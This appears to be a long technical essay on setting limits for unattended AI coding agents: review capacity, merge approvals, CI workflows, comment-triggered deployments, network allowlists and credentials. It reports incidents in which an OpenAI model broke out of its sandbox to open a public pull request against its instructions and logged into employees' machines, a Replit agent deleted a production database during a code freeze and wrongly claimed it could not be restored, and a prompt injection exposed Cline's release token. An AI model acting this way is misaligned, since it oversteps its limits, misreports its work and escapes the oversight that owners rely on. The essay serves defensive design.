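The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests were still approved without a comment, but the total number of pull requests tripled, so there were far more of these approvals. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

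Those reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and they approved the additional work without comment. This evidence comes from a single, unusually enthusiastic company. When He and colleagues compared pull requests from the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were no less likely than others to get a human review. So the reviewers were apparently short of time for everyone's code, not just the agents'.

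Individual reviewers may also relax with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

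Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. Better code would also lead a sensible reviewer to approve more and comment less. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found approval rising with experience but not the predicted lower-effort wording, which weakens the case for habituation somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues point out that they found an opposite trend, with fewer agent pull requests going unreviewed over time. The two findings are compatible, because a project can start sending every change to a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

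A rough calculation shows when reading stops being realistic. It is only an illustration, and the reading speed is an assumption. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to open a pull request and understand its purpose, and then reads five changed lines a minute. For *n* pull requests of *L* lines each,

minutes = *n* × (5 + *L* / 5)

The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 lines to 61. Agents sometimes write much larger ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that the median pull request for code that sets up servers and networks was 71 lines for people and 302 for agents whose involvement the pull request did not disclose.

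| Pull requests per night | 61 lines each | 302 lines each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 min | 1 h 5 min |
| 5 | 1 h 26 min | 5 h 27 min |
| 20 | 5 h 44 min | 21 h 48 min |

A reviewer with two hours each morning could read about seven of the smaller pull requests. If twenty were waiting, she would have six minutes for each, which leaves one minute for 61 lines of code after the first five. If a company doubles the number of agents it runs overnight without adding reviewers, a human merge will therefore reflect less review.

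### Can they judge what they read?

A reviewer who reads every line can still miss what a change breaks elsewhere. In the harmful version of the refund fix, the pull request shows one changed line in the shared rounding function and a passing refund test, but not the invoicing code that the change breaks. A colleague who has worked on invoices would probably object at once, but anyone else would have to think to search for other uses of the function. The login key in the example from Bouras and colleagues is even harder to catch, because one long string of random characters looks much like another, so a reviewer would have to ask where the key came from.

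Some evidence suggests that people engage with what agents write. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research showing that comments on agents' pull requests are most often about whether the code works correctly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size, and drew about 9% more human comments.

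He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it does count against the more alarming predictions, but reverts miss any fault that nobody has noticed yet. *Who Finishes the Job?* also cites a study of how long agents' code survives, which found that people modify it less often than human code but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections.

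All of this research observes ordinary work, where nobody knows how many errors there were to find. An experiment that planted known faults in agents' pull requests and counted how many reviewers caught would be more conclusive. The closest result is Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which people did badly, but those prompts concerned single commands in the middle of a session. A reviewer of a finished change has more information, including its tests and a description.

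### Is the merged code the reviewed code?

Suppose a colleague reads commit D and approves it. The agent then pushes another commit, F, to the same branch to fix a failing formatting check. If the server treats the approval as covering the whole branch, a later merge will include F, which nobody has read. An agent that is still running, or anyone else who can push to the branch, can cause this by accident.

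The remedy is to attach the approval to an exact state of the code. *mergedog*, a May 2026 post that Anthropic's Claude drafted and ezyang edited, describes a program that does this for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch gets many pull requests from outsiders. After a maintainer approves one, mergedog starts tests, reads the results and fixes small errors, work that could otherwise bring the maintainer back several times over the following days.

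When a maintainer approves a pull request, mergedog records two things as trusted: the exact contents of the files at that moment, and the text visible on the pull request's page. It then goes through a loop:

1. It confirms that the latest commit is trusted, either because a maintainer approved that state or because mergedog made the commit itself.
2. It starts the tests if they are waiting for a maintainer's permission, and reads the results.
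3. If tests have failed, it runs Claude, which either makes one commit to fix them or concludes that the failures have nothing to do with the change.
4. If they have passed and the branch is based on a version of `main` more than a week old, it merges the newer `main` into the branch. It then runs a larger set of tests.
5. When those pass, it posts a summary of everything Claude did and waits for a person to give the merge command.

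Mergedog stops if anyone outside the trusted set adds a commit or comment after the approval. This keeps the maintainer from merging unread code and protects Claude from prompt injection, since Claude never reads an outsider's late comment. Mergedog also removes material a maintainer could easily have overlooked, such as earlier versions of the files and the contents of collapsed sections on the page.

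Two of ezyang's examples show what the maintainer still does. In one, seven tests failed, and Claude concluded that the change caused none of the failures. It attributed some to lost network connections, one to a timeout, and three to a test already known to be unreliable. ezyang read the reasoning, agreed, and merged the change despite the failures. In the other, Claude spent about four minutes on a crash and a formatting problem and corrected two files.

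In the second case, the maintainer's approval still stands after Mergedog adds its own commits, so the code that reaches `main` can include changes Claude made after the approval. The maintainer gets a summary of those changes before giving the merge command, but the program that made the changes also writes the summary. Skipping a second approval is sensible for a formatting fix. For `payments`, a stricter rule would cancel the approval whenever the files change, whoever changed them, and a hosting server can apply this rule automatically.

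Even with an exact match, if `main` has moved to E since the agent started, the merged result combines D with E, and the reviewer has seen only D. The two may merge without a conflict and still not work together, for example because E makes the invoicing code call the function that D changes. Rerunning the tests on the combined code, as mergedog does when the branch is old enough, catches this if a test covers it.

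### How much worse is a bad merge than a bad branch?

In `payments`, a faulty commit on `fix-refund` affects nobody until someone uses it, unless the push starts other automation, and the developer can delete the branch. The same commit on `main` is live within minutes. Colleagues also start their next branches from `main`, so they copy the fault into their own work. Agents that start there the following night load the instructions in the merged `AGENTS.md`.

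A bad merge does more harm when the company can't undo its effects. Reverting a commit restores the code but doesn't undo everything the code did in the meantime. If a merged bug makes refunds a cent too high for a morning, the company loses a few euros and fixes the function. If the merge added an attacker's key to the login code, reverting it doesn't recover the customer records the attacker has already copied.

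The gap narrows in a project where merging doesn't deploy anything. A team that releases once a month, after a week of testing, has another chance to catch the fault, and its riskiest step is the release. A library that other companies download is similar. In such projects the restriction should probably cover whatever step publishes the code, because if the release after a human merge is automatic, the protection is only as good as the merge review.

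### The case for letting agents merge

Teams have used automatic merging for years without giving up control. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a setting that merges a pull request once all required reviews and checks have passed. A person still makes the decision if the repository requires a colleague's approval, and the setting only saves them from waiting for the tests. But if the repository requires only checks, a pull request can reach `main` without anyone having read it. You therefore can't tell whether people decide what goes in just from knowing that a repository uses auto-merge.

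Anyone with write permission can turn on auto-merge for a pull request, so a rule that stops an agent from merging also has to stop it from enabling auto-merge. GitHub turns auto-merge off if someone without write permission pushes to the branch, but not if the push comes from an account with write permission, which coding agents often use. A developer who enables auto-merge while the agent is still working may therefore be accepting commits she hasn't seen.

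Anthropic's *Preview, review, and merge with Claude Code*, from February 2026, describes a similar feature on the agent's side, in which the desktop app watches a pull request after the agent opens it. With one option switched on, Claude tries to fix any failed checks, and with another it tries to merge once all checks pass. The first task can therefore be merged while the developer works on a second. Branch protection on the server should still apply, but in a repository without required approvals, the checks alone determine whether the code is merged, and the agent may have edited the tests they run.

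The strongest argument for going further comes from a team at OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team spent five months building an internal product without any person writing code. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote the application, its tests and its documentation, about a million lines in total. Three engineers, later seven, directed it through roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

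People on the team may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. Agents often merge their own pull requests. Few checks block a merge, and the team often reruns an unreliable test later. Lopopolo's reason is that when agents produce far more than people can look at, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

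The arithmetic supports him. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At the reading speed assumed earlier, reading 3.5 of them a day would take each engineer about eight hours. According to Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, Lopopolo recalled that the team learned to trust the code's quality out of necessity, when a third engineer joined and pull requests arrived faster than anyone could review them.

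The team put its checking effort into rules that software can enforce on every line of code, regardless of how tired the engineers are. Custom programs reject code that breaks the planned structure of the application, and their error messages include repair instructions for the agent. Agents can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it, and record a video of a bug before and after the fix. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Now scheduled agents look for departures from a written list of principles and propose corrections. A person could review most of these in under a minute, and they then merge automatically.

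He and colleagues' results also support this side. Their company replaced much of its human review with automated review, and the share of reverts did not rise. Half of all pull requests there got an approval without a comment, and where that happens, requiring a person to merge may add little besides delay.

However, automated reviewers can miss code that breaks a rule particular to the business, which matters for `payments`. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models reviewed Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude found every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step too early or a wrong rule for leap years. When the code was wrong only because it broke a business rule, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. For one function that calculated an interest rate by the wrong method,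 all five reviews complained about something else and declared the calculation correct. Adding models from other companies did not remove the pattern. With five functions per experiment, the percentages mean little, but "refunds round down and tax rounds up" is this kind of rule. A person who doesn't know it would miss the error too, but the company can send the pull request to someone who does.

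Lopopolo writes that merging this freely "would be irresponsible" for a team with less output, that the results depend on this repository's tooling, and that nobody knows how well such a code base stays coherent over years. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. He doesn't report how many faults reached them or how long repairs took, and both figures are needed to check that corrections take little effort.

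### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that reviewers are short of time and that some changes need no human attention. They differ mainly over the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a change which has passed its checks is harmful, *d* the chance that a reviewer would catch the harm, *C* the cost of merging it, and *R* the cost of the review, including the wait. Requiring a person is worthwhile when

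*p* × *d* × *C* > *R*

Suppose one change in a hundred is harmful, the reviewer catches half of those, and each review takes 17 minutes, ignoring any harm from the delay. Review is then worthwhile if the average harmful merge does damage equivalent to more than 57 hours of work. If the reviewer is hurried and catches only one in ten, the threshold is about 290 hours. For an internal product whose agents can repair most faults in an hour, review seems a waste of time at either rate. For a service that holds customers' money, a single serious incident could do damage equivalent to far more than 290 hours of work.

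The formula treats harmful changes as accidents that happen at a steady rate. An attacker who has planted text in the repository will instead aim for a change that passes the checks and does the most damage. Both He and colleagues and Lopopolo rely on experience with ordinary bugs, which provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. The OpenAI team built its repository from scratch with its own engineers, so it probably had less hostile text to worry about than a project that accepts bug reports from the public.

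Lopopolo and defenders of the human merge also disagree about where people should spend their attention. Lopopolo wants engineers to choose the work, define success, and turn their objections into permanent rules. Defenders of the human merge want someone to look at each change, because a rule covers only the faults someone has already thought of. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a response to Lopopolo on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, takes a middle position, arguing that a good harness should direct human input to where it is most important, without necessarily trying to eliminate it. In `payments`, the server could then merge a spelling correction in the documentation by itself, but a change to the rounding function, which decides how much money customers get back, would wait for someone who knows the invoicing code.

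## Effects that need no merge

If the person who decides whether to merge the refund fix reads every line and never makes a mistake, the agent can't harm `main` or anything that depends on it. But before anyone looks at the pull request, the agent's push may have started tests on another machine, a comment may have started a deployment, and data the agent read may have left the company.

A direct effect is a change the agent makes with its own permissions, such as moving the `fix-refund` branch, opening a pull request or deleting a row from a database. A triggered effect is a change that other automation makes in response to something the agent is allowed to do. Limits on the agent's account restrict only direct effects, because the automation uses its own accounts, often with broader permissions.

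### Listing what an agent can set off

A team can work out in advance what an agent could cause without a person's help. It starts with the actions the agent may take, adds whatever automation can do in response, and repeats this for the new effects until nothing new appears. If *A* is the set of permitted actions and *T*(*x*) is the set of effects that automation can produce in response to *x*, then

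*R*₀ = *A*

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ ⋃ *T*(*x*), for all *x* in *R*ₙ

and the answer is the first *R*ₙ that equals *R*ₙ₊₁. A team has a limited number of automated tools, each with a limited number of effects, so the calculation ends even if two tools keep starting each other.

If a workflow runs code from the agent's branch, *T* has to include everything the workflow's credentials permit, whatever steps the workflow defines. The agent may have written that code, which runs with the workflow's permissions, much as Hardy's compiler used its own permissions to write to a file that a user had named.

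Suppose the agent in `payments` may push to `fix-refund` and open a pull request, but may not post comments. Three automated tools watch the repository:

- A test workflow runs after each push. It holds a password for the staging database, which is a rehearsal copy of the live one, and a token for posting test results as comments.
- An outside hosting company builds a preview of each pull request, a temporary copy of the site with invented customers, so that reviewers can try the change.
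- An infrastructure tool changes the company's live servers to match the configuration files in a pull request. It does so when a comment there contains a certain command, and it accepts the command from any account that can comment.

| Round | New effects | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commits on `fix-refund`, a pull request | The agent's own permissions |
| 1 | The test workflow runs the branch's code | The push |
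| 1 | The branch's code appears at a preview address | The pull request |
| 2 | Changes to the staging database, comments on the pull request | The code that the test workflow runs |
| 3 | Changes to the live servers | A comment that the infrastructure tool accepts |
| 4 | Nothing new | |

`main` points to commit C the whole time. Even though the agent is forbidden to comment, its code can still do so because it runs in a workflow that has permission to comment.

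If a person has to approve each workflow run, then until they do, the tests don't start, no comment appears, and the agent can't affect the live servers. The preview still appears, because the hosting company builds it outside GitHub's automation service. A team therefore has to check whether the approval step covers each tool.

A team can also use the list to decide where to require approval. According to Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*, GitHub does not allow the agents it hosts to start an irreversible change without a person. In the example, the team can take down the preview or restore the staging database from a backup, but it cannot retrieve data that the test code has sent to a stranger.

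By design, the method overstates risk, because it finds what could happen rather than what probably will. It can also understate risk, because it misses any tool left off the list, and the list goes out of date when someone changes a setting.

### CI workflows on an unmerged branch

According to GitHub, Copilot cloud agent can't read the secrets that a team stores for GitHub Actions, either in its sessions or in the steps that prepare its environment. But a workflow that tests Copilot's branch runs code that Copilot wrote, and if the workflow uses those secrets, it may pass them to that code.

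GitHub deals with this by asking a person to approve the run. In April 2025, it announced that Copilot's actions would no longer start workflows automatically (GitHub, 2025). It applied the procedure it already had for outsiders who propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. By default, workflows now wait until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises that person to inspect the changes first, especially any edits in `.github/workflows/`, the folder that holds the workflow definitions.

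A reviewer often waits for a colleague's pull request to pass its tests before reading the code, but she has to read Copilot's code before the tests run, because running them is part of the risk. Her approval permits only the run, so she still has to decide about the merge afterwards.

The approval step is inconvenient for overnight work. If the agent pushes at seven in the evening, the workflows wait until morning. The agent can still run the refund test in its own environment because that test needs no secrets, but it can't find out whether its change passes the tests that need them.

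GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for approval to run workflows slows feedback, and introduces a setting that lets repository administrators remove the requirement. Approval is still required by default. GitHub's documentation warns that skipping it may give unreviewed code written by Copilot write access to the repository or access to Actions secrets.

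Copilot's own credential is restricted to one branch, but a workflow's token may be able to write to others. If Copilot's code runs in such a workflow, it can change branches that the agent itself can't. Branch protection on `main` still applies, unless the workflow's account has permission to bypass it.

If the workflows have no secrets and only read-only tokens, the approval protects little, and a team that wants faster feedback can reasonably remove it. However, the setting applies to the whole repository, so a single workflow with a deployment key is a good reason to keep the approval.

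The approval also interrupts chains of automation. A team can set Copilot to start on a schedule or in response to an event, and GitHub notes that an issue or pull request from one automation could start another. The second agent may still do its work, but the workflows on its pull request won't run until a person approves them. As further precautions against these chains, GitHub has automations ignore events from people without write access by default, and lets each automation's owner choose which tools it can use.

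Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, sorted incoming issues with an AI agent that ran in a GitHub Actions workflow with broad privileges. According to *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Khan, a prompt injection flaw in the workflow put the credentials for Cline's production releases at risk from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited the flaw.

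On 17 February, somebody used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of security flaws, gives the time as 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The release also installed an unrelated, non-malicious program. According to the security company Miggo, the rest of the package was identical to the previous release, and a corrected version appeared just under eight hours later. The flaw Khan found would explain how the token leaked, though the dates alone don't prove it.

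Neither limiting pushes to one branch nor requiring a human to merge would have stopped this release, because anyone with a publishing token can upload a package to npm without touching the repository. Mediated git would have mattered only in its strictest form. With a staged write, the agent that sorted the issues would have had no write permissions, which would at least have reduced what an attacker could gain by manipulating it.

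The token also had more access than its job required. Khan explains that the credentials for Cline's nightly builds (automatic test releases) had the same access as those for production because of how the package registries design credentials. Cline has since revoked the stolen token and now publishes through OIDC, a standard that lets a GitHub workflow prove its identity to npm without a stored token.

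### Comments that start deployments

Permission to comment can be risky even though a comment changes no code, because some teams use comments as commands. Anthropic's examples are Atlantis and Terraform Cloud, which set up servers and networks from configuration files, and custom GitHub workflows that start when someone comments.

Anthropic raises the subject because of auto-fix, a feature of Claude Code's cloud sessions. With auto-fix on, Claude receives failed checks and reviewers' comments from a pull request. It pushes a fix if one is clear and asks the developer if a comment is ambiguous or calls for a significant design change. Claude may also reply to the reviewer on GitHub.

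Claude posts those replies under the developer's account. Each is labeled as coming from Claude Code, so a colleague reading it can tell, but a program that checks only the account name will treat it as the developer's. Anthropic therefore warns that Claude's replies can start comment-triggered workflows. It advises users to review their automation before they turn on auto-fix, and to consider leaving auto-fix off wherever a comment can deploy infrastructure or run privileged operations.

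Most replies would have no such effect, because these tools usually act only on a particular command. But suppose a reviewer of the refund fix writes, "Can we apply this to staging and see?" A developer would know whether that was a question or a request, but an agent might take it as a request and post the command from the developer's account. The infrastructure tool would accept the command because the developer is on its list of trusted people.

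None of the three restrictions prevents this, because the comment isn't a push, it changes no branch, and the deployment happens before the merge. A team can stop it by denying the agent permission to comment, as long as the agent's code can't comment through a workflow either. The team can also give the agent its own account, so that the infrastructure tool can accept commands from people and ignore the agent's.

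An agent can also change issues without a merge. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced controls for such changes. The agent gives a reason and a confidence level for each change, and administrators choose how confident the agent must be for a change to apply automatically. Other changes remain suggestions until someone approves them. GitHub describes these approvals as "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can still change them directly.

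A wrong label does little harm by itself, but it can do more if another agent selects its work by label. An agent can also do more harm by closing the only report of a serious bug. The model of triggered effects should therefore include changes to issues, even when a team has configured its agent to suggest them.

### Reading data and sending it out

An agent with no permission to write anywhere could still do serious harm by reading a customer list and sending it to someone. Review before a merge doesn't protect against this, because rejecting the agent's code doesn't get the data back.

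Coding agents can often read more files than they can change. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's local sandbox confines changes to the project folder but by default lets commands read almost the whole computer. The developer can block commands from reading other folders, such as her home directory. Until she does, the limit on network connections is the main safeguard against private files leaving her machine.

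Network limits are usually an allowlist of sites that the agent may contact. A coding agent needs access to some sites to download the libraries its project uses. Most products also exempt the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as databases and chat systems, from these limits. A program that offers such tools is an MCP server, and Anthropic calls its ready-made connections "connectors".

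GitHub and Anthropic both start from an allowlist by default. Cursor's cloud agents, by contrast, have internet access by default and run all terminal commands without asking, according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*.

| Product | What the agent can contact by default | What the limit doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, package and container registries, and a few supporting services | MCP servers, configured setup steps |
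| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Package registries and other listed domains | GitHub (which has its own proxy), connectors, sites with a stored key, Anthropic's API |
| Claude Code's local sandbox | Domains the developer approves | Tools other than shell commands |
| Cursor's cloud agents | Any site | Everything, until the owner sets a limit |

The exceptions exist for practical reasons. Zhade writes that GitHub lets MCP traffic bypass the firewall "to balance security and usability". Anthropic's model runs on Anthropic's own servers, so a cloud session has to contact them even when its owner has turned off all other network access. Anthropic acknowledges that this connection may allow data to leave the session's machine. Connectors use the same channel, so an owner who turns off the network but leaves a chat connector on has not isolated the agent.

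An allowlist also restricts where data goes but not what it contains. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak, because the same domain serves both a company's private repositories and everyone else's public ones. The default proxy for the local sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what a program sends. Its control over destinations is also imperfect, and Anthropic recommends a stricter proxy for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

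Credentials can turn a harmless destination into a risky one. In its advice on secure deployment, Anthropic tells users to make sure an agent with permissive credentials for an allowed site can't use the site to send data out. For example, an agent that could otherwise only download from a package registry can upload a package for anyone to read if it holds a publishing token.

GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass its firewall and that nobody should treat it as a comprehensive security solution. The firewall is probably more useful against accidents and simple injections. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible, so a developer can see that something in the run tried to reach an unexpected site.

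An agent can publish its work without a merge. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model that works alone for long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then opened a public pull request.

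OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Another company was evaluating the model on the same contest when it read the pull request, and it credited the source.

A human merge made no difference here, since the information became public when the pull request opened. Opening a pull request is also the one step GitHub lets Copilot take by itself. That is sensible in a private repository, but in a public one it lets Copilot publish information without human approval.

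The other two restrictions could have helped. A credential limited to one branch of one private repository would not have worked for a public contest, and a git service that accepts only listed repositories would have refused the request. But both restrictions work only if the agent has no other route to GitHub and no other credential for it. This model got out of its sandbox, so a checking service inside the sandbox might not have been enough. According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up on the pull request at the same obstacle, so a sandbox that contained earlier models in tests may not contain a more persistent one.

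OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a monitor can also make mistakes, but unlike a check on single commands, it addresses long runs in which each step may look acceptable but the outcome isn't.

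### Credentials and connectors for other systems

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a browser-based app builder, deleted a production database. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, who was at most twelve days into a coding experiment, NDTV reported. According to Tom's Hardware, the deletion happened during a code freeze, so Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. The agent then told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data by hand.

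None of the three restrictions would have prevented the deletion. The database wasn't in a repository, so the agent could delete it without a push, git command or merge. The code freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. That separation applies least privilege to databases, since an agent that can reach only the development database can't delete production data.

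For `payments`, the equivalent is to give the agent no password for the live database, because the refund test needs only a few made-up charges. Other tasks do need outside services, and for those it matters how the agent gets access.

The simplest way to give the agent a key is to put it in an environment variable, a named value that every program in the session can read. The agent can then use the key, but can also print it in a log or commit it by mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic told users not to put credentials in its cloud environments, because anyone who used an environment could read them and there was no separate store for secrets.

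By November Anthropic had added network secrets, which work like the GitHub token behind the git proxy, so the agent can use a key without being able to read it. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent's programs receive a placeholder and a proxy supplies the real key based on the request's destination.

Keeping the key in a proxy stops the agent from reading it but doesn't protect the service it gives access to. If the key has administrative rights over a database, the agent can still send a request to delete every table, and the proxy will attach the key to it. A team should therefore choose a key with few permissions before hiding it behind a proxy.

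A stored key can also widen access, because sessions can contact the sites listed for a network secret even if the environment's network level would otherwise block them. The secret applies to every session in that environment, whoever starts it, until someone deletes it. If a developer adds a key to a shared environment for one migration in March, an agent fixing a spelling mistake in June can still use it. Using a separate environment for each kind of task avoids this but takes some extra setup.

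An agent can sometimes use a service without a credential because of the network it runs on. Copilot normally runs on a fresh machine that GitHub hosts, but a company can run it on its own machines instead, and GitHub cites access to internal resources as one reason to do so. Many internal services trust any computer inside the company's network. An agent running there has ambient authority over those services, which an administrator won't notice by checking only the agent's credentials.

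OpenAI reports a milder example from the replay of its long-running model. After finding that a machine it had been using was missing, the model logged in to the same employee's other live machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines but failed. The model could reach whatever the employee's account could open, which was much more than the task required.

Connectors need the same care as keys. A connector to a chat system lets the agent send messages, and one to a cloud provider may let it delete servers. Neither action produces a commit that anyone could review. Anthropic advises users to turn off every connector a session doesn't need. Some connector calls also wait for the developer's approval, which is a reasonable protection while she is at her desk. But a waiting session counts as inactive, and Anthropic stops inactive sessions after a while. If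 the agent requests approval at midnight, the session may have stopped by the time she answers.

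## Setting the limits for unattended runs

A scheduled task gives the agent the same instruction every night, however much the repository has changed. Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test in payments", knowing which test is failing, and then schedules the same task to run nightly. On some nights no test will be failing, and on others five will be, three of them because a colleague is halfway through a change.

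Repetition also gives a rare mistake more chances. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing something harmful on any one night, and the nights are independent. The chance of at least one harmful night in *n* is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 92% over the 250 or so weeknights in a year. A risk that seems acceptable for one evening may not be acceptable for a standing job.

When a developer is present, the agent can ask before it acts, as Claude Code does in what Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls Manual mode. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer or to stop the agent if something goes wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A scheduled job therefore needs a limit on rounds or hours as well as on branches.

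If an event starts the run, somebody else chooses the moment, and often supplies part of the text the agent reads.

### Copilot automations and Claude Code routines

GitHub announced Copilot automations in June 2026, in *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*. An automation is a saved prompt with a trigger and a list of tools, and each time the trigger fires, it starts a Copilot cloud agent session. One example in GitHub's *About Copilot automations* is a nightly run that looks for broken tests on `main`, tries to fix them and proposes the result as a draft, which is nearly the same as the refund job. Claude Code's routines (the "scheduled tasks" of Anthropic's November documentation) do similar work. The table gives the routines' settings as Anthropic described them in June.

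| | Copilot automations | Claude Code routines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | One | One or more |
| What can start a run | A schedule, an issue, a comment, a pull request or new commits on one | A schedule, a pull request, a release or a request from another program |
| What the agent can use | The tools its creator selects | Every connected service, unless its creator removes it |
| Events from people without write access | Ignored by default | Excluded only if the creator adds a suitable filter |
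| Name on the work | Its creator's | Its creator's |

Routines had no approval prompts during a run, so Claude could use any tool from an included connector, including tools that write. A developer who forgot to review the list would have given her test-fixing agent permission to post in the company's chat, and she might never have noticed because the job would still have succeeded. If she forgets to select a tool for a Copilot automation, the job fails and she finds out the next day. GitHub's arrangement is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

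GitHub also offers a button that suggests tools based on the prompt. Like CapScope, it predicts what the task needs, but here a person can correct the prediction before the first run.

The weak point of Copilot automations is that only their creators can see them. Anyone with write access to a private repository can create one, and even the repository's administrators can't see it. GitHub stores automations outside git, so they have no version history and never go through a pull request. Administrators can read the sessions an automation has started, and GitHub lets organisations switch automations off for a repository, but administrators can't look up which jobs will run tonight. A company might require two people to approve a one-line change to a CI workflow and still let any developer schedule an agent without telling anyone. This isn't a serious hole, because the agent is limited to a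 single branch and a human has to merge its work.

### Limits for four jobs

Each of these four jobs is hard to do under at least one of the three restrictions. In all four, the agent has no deployment keys or publishing tokens and can't force-push or delete branches.

| | Nightly dependency update | Edit to a CI workflow | Stranger's issue | Change in two repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | One new branch | One new branch | None | One new branch in each |
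| Git operations | Commit, ordinary push | The same, except for the workflow file | Read only | Commit, ordinary push |
| Who merges | A person | A person who maintains the automation | Nobody, as there is no code | A person in each repository |
| Trigger | Schedule | A person's request | A new issue | A person's request, or a merge in one of them |
| Credentials | Package downloads, push to the branch | Push to the branch | Read the code, suggest labels | One for each repository |

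### A nightly dependency update

A dependency is a library that the project uses but other people maintain. Every night the agent looks for new versions, changes the version numbers in one or two files, runs the tests and proposes the result. The staged-write system in GitHub Agentic Workflows rejects patches to those files by default, so the owner has to make an exception, which should name only those files.

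Two tokens that can write to the same branch may differ in what their pushes can trigger. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit on GitHub's agents, most actions performed with a workflow's built-in token don't start further workflows, but actions performed with a personal access token or an app's token can.

When an agent adds a library and runs the tests, the library's code runs too, so a malicious release can act inside the agent's environment before anyone sees the pull request. By default, GitHub checks the dependencies that Copilot adds against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, but the database won't include a malicious release that nobody has reported. The unauthorised version of Cline's tool was on npm for just under eight hours, in the early morning in California, when many nightly jobs run. A rule against installing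 versions less than a day old would have excluded it.

Requiring a human to merge is a weaker safeguard for dependency updates than for ordinary code. The reviewer sees only that the version has changed from 4.1.2 to 4.1.3, and few people will check what changed in the library itself.

The main drawback is delay. If a library publishes a security fix at ten in the evening, the fix waits until the next day at the earliest, or longer under the rule about new versions. A team can let a person waive the waiting period for an urgent fix, since someone has probably read the announcement by then.

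### A fix that edits a CI workflow

Suppose the refund test fails only on GitHub, because the workflow installs an old version of Python. The repair is one line in `.github/workflows/test.yml`.

*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, `/ship`, that commits a developer's pending changes, opens a pull request and deals with the comments and failed checks that follow. It doesn't commit changes to anything in `.github/` or to files that set rules for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`, so the developer has to commit those herself. An unattended run can divide the work the same way. The agent pushes the rest of the repair and puts the proposed line in the pull request's description, and a person adds it in the morning.

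The line about workflow files deserves this treatment because these files determine what the company's automation does with its secrets. For some events, GitHub runs the branch's version of the file, so an edit can take effect before the merge unless someone has to approve the run. After the merge, every later run uses the edited version.

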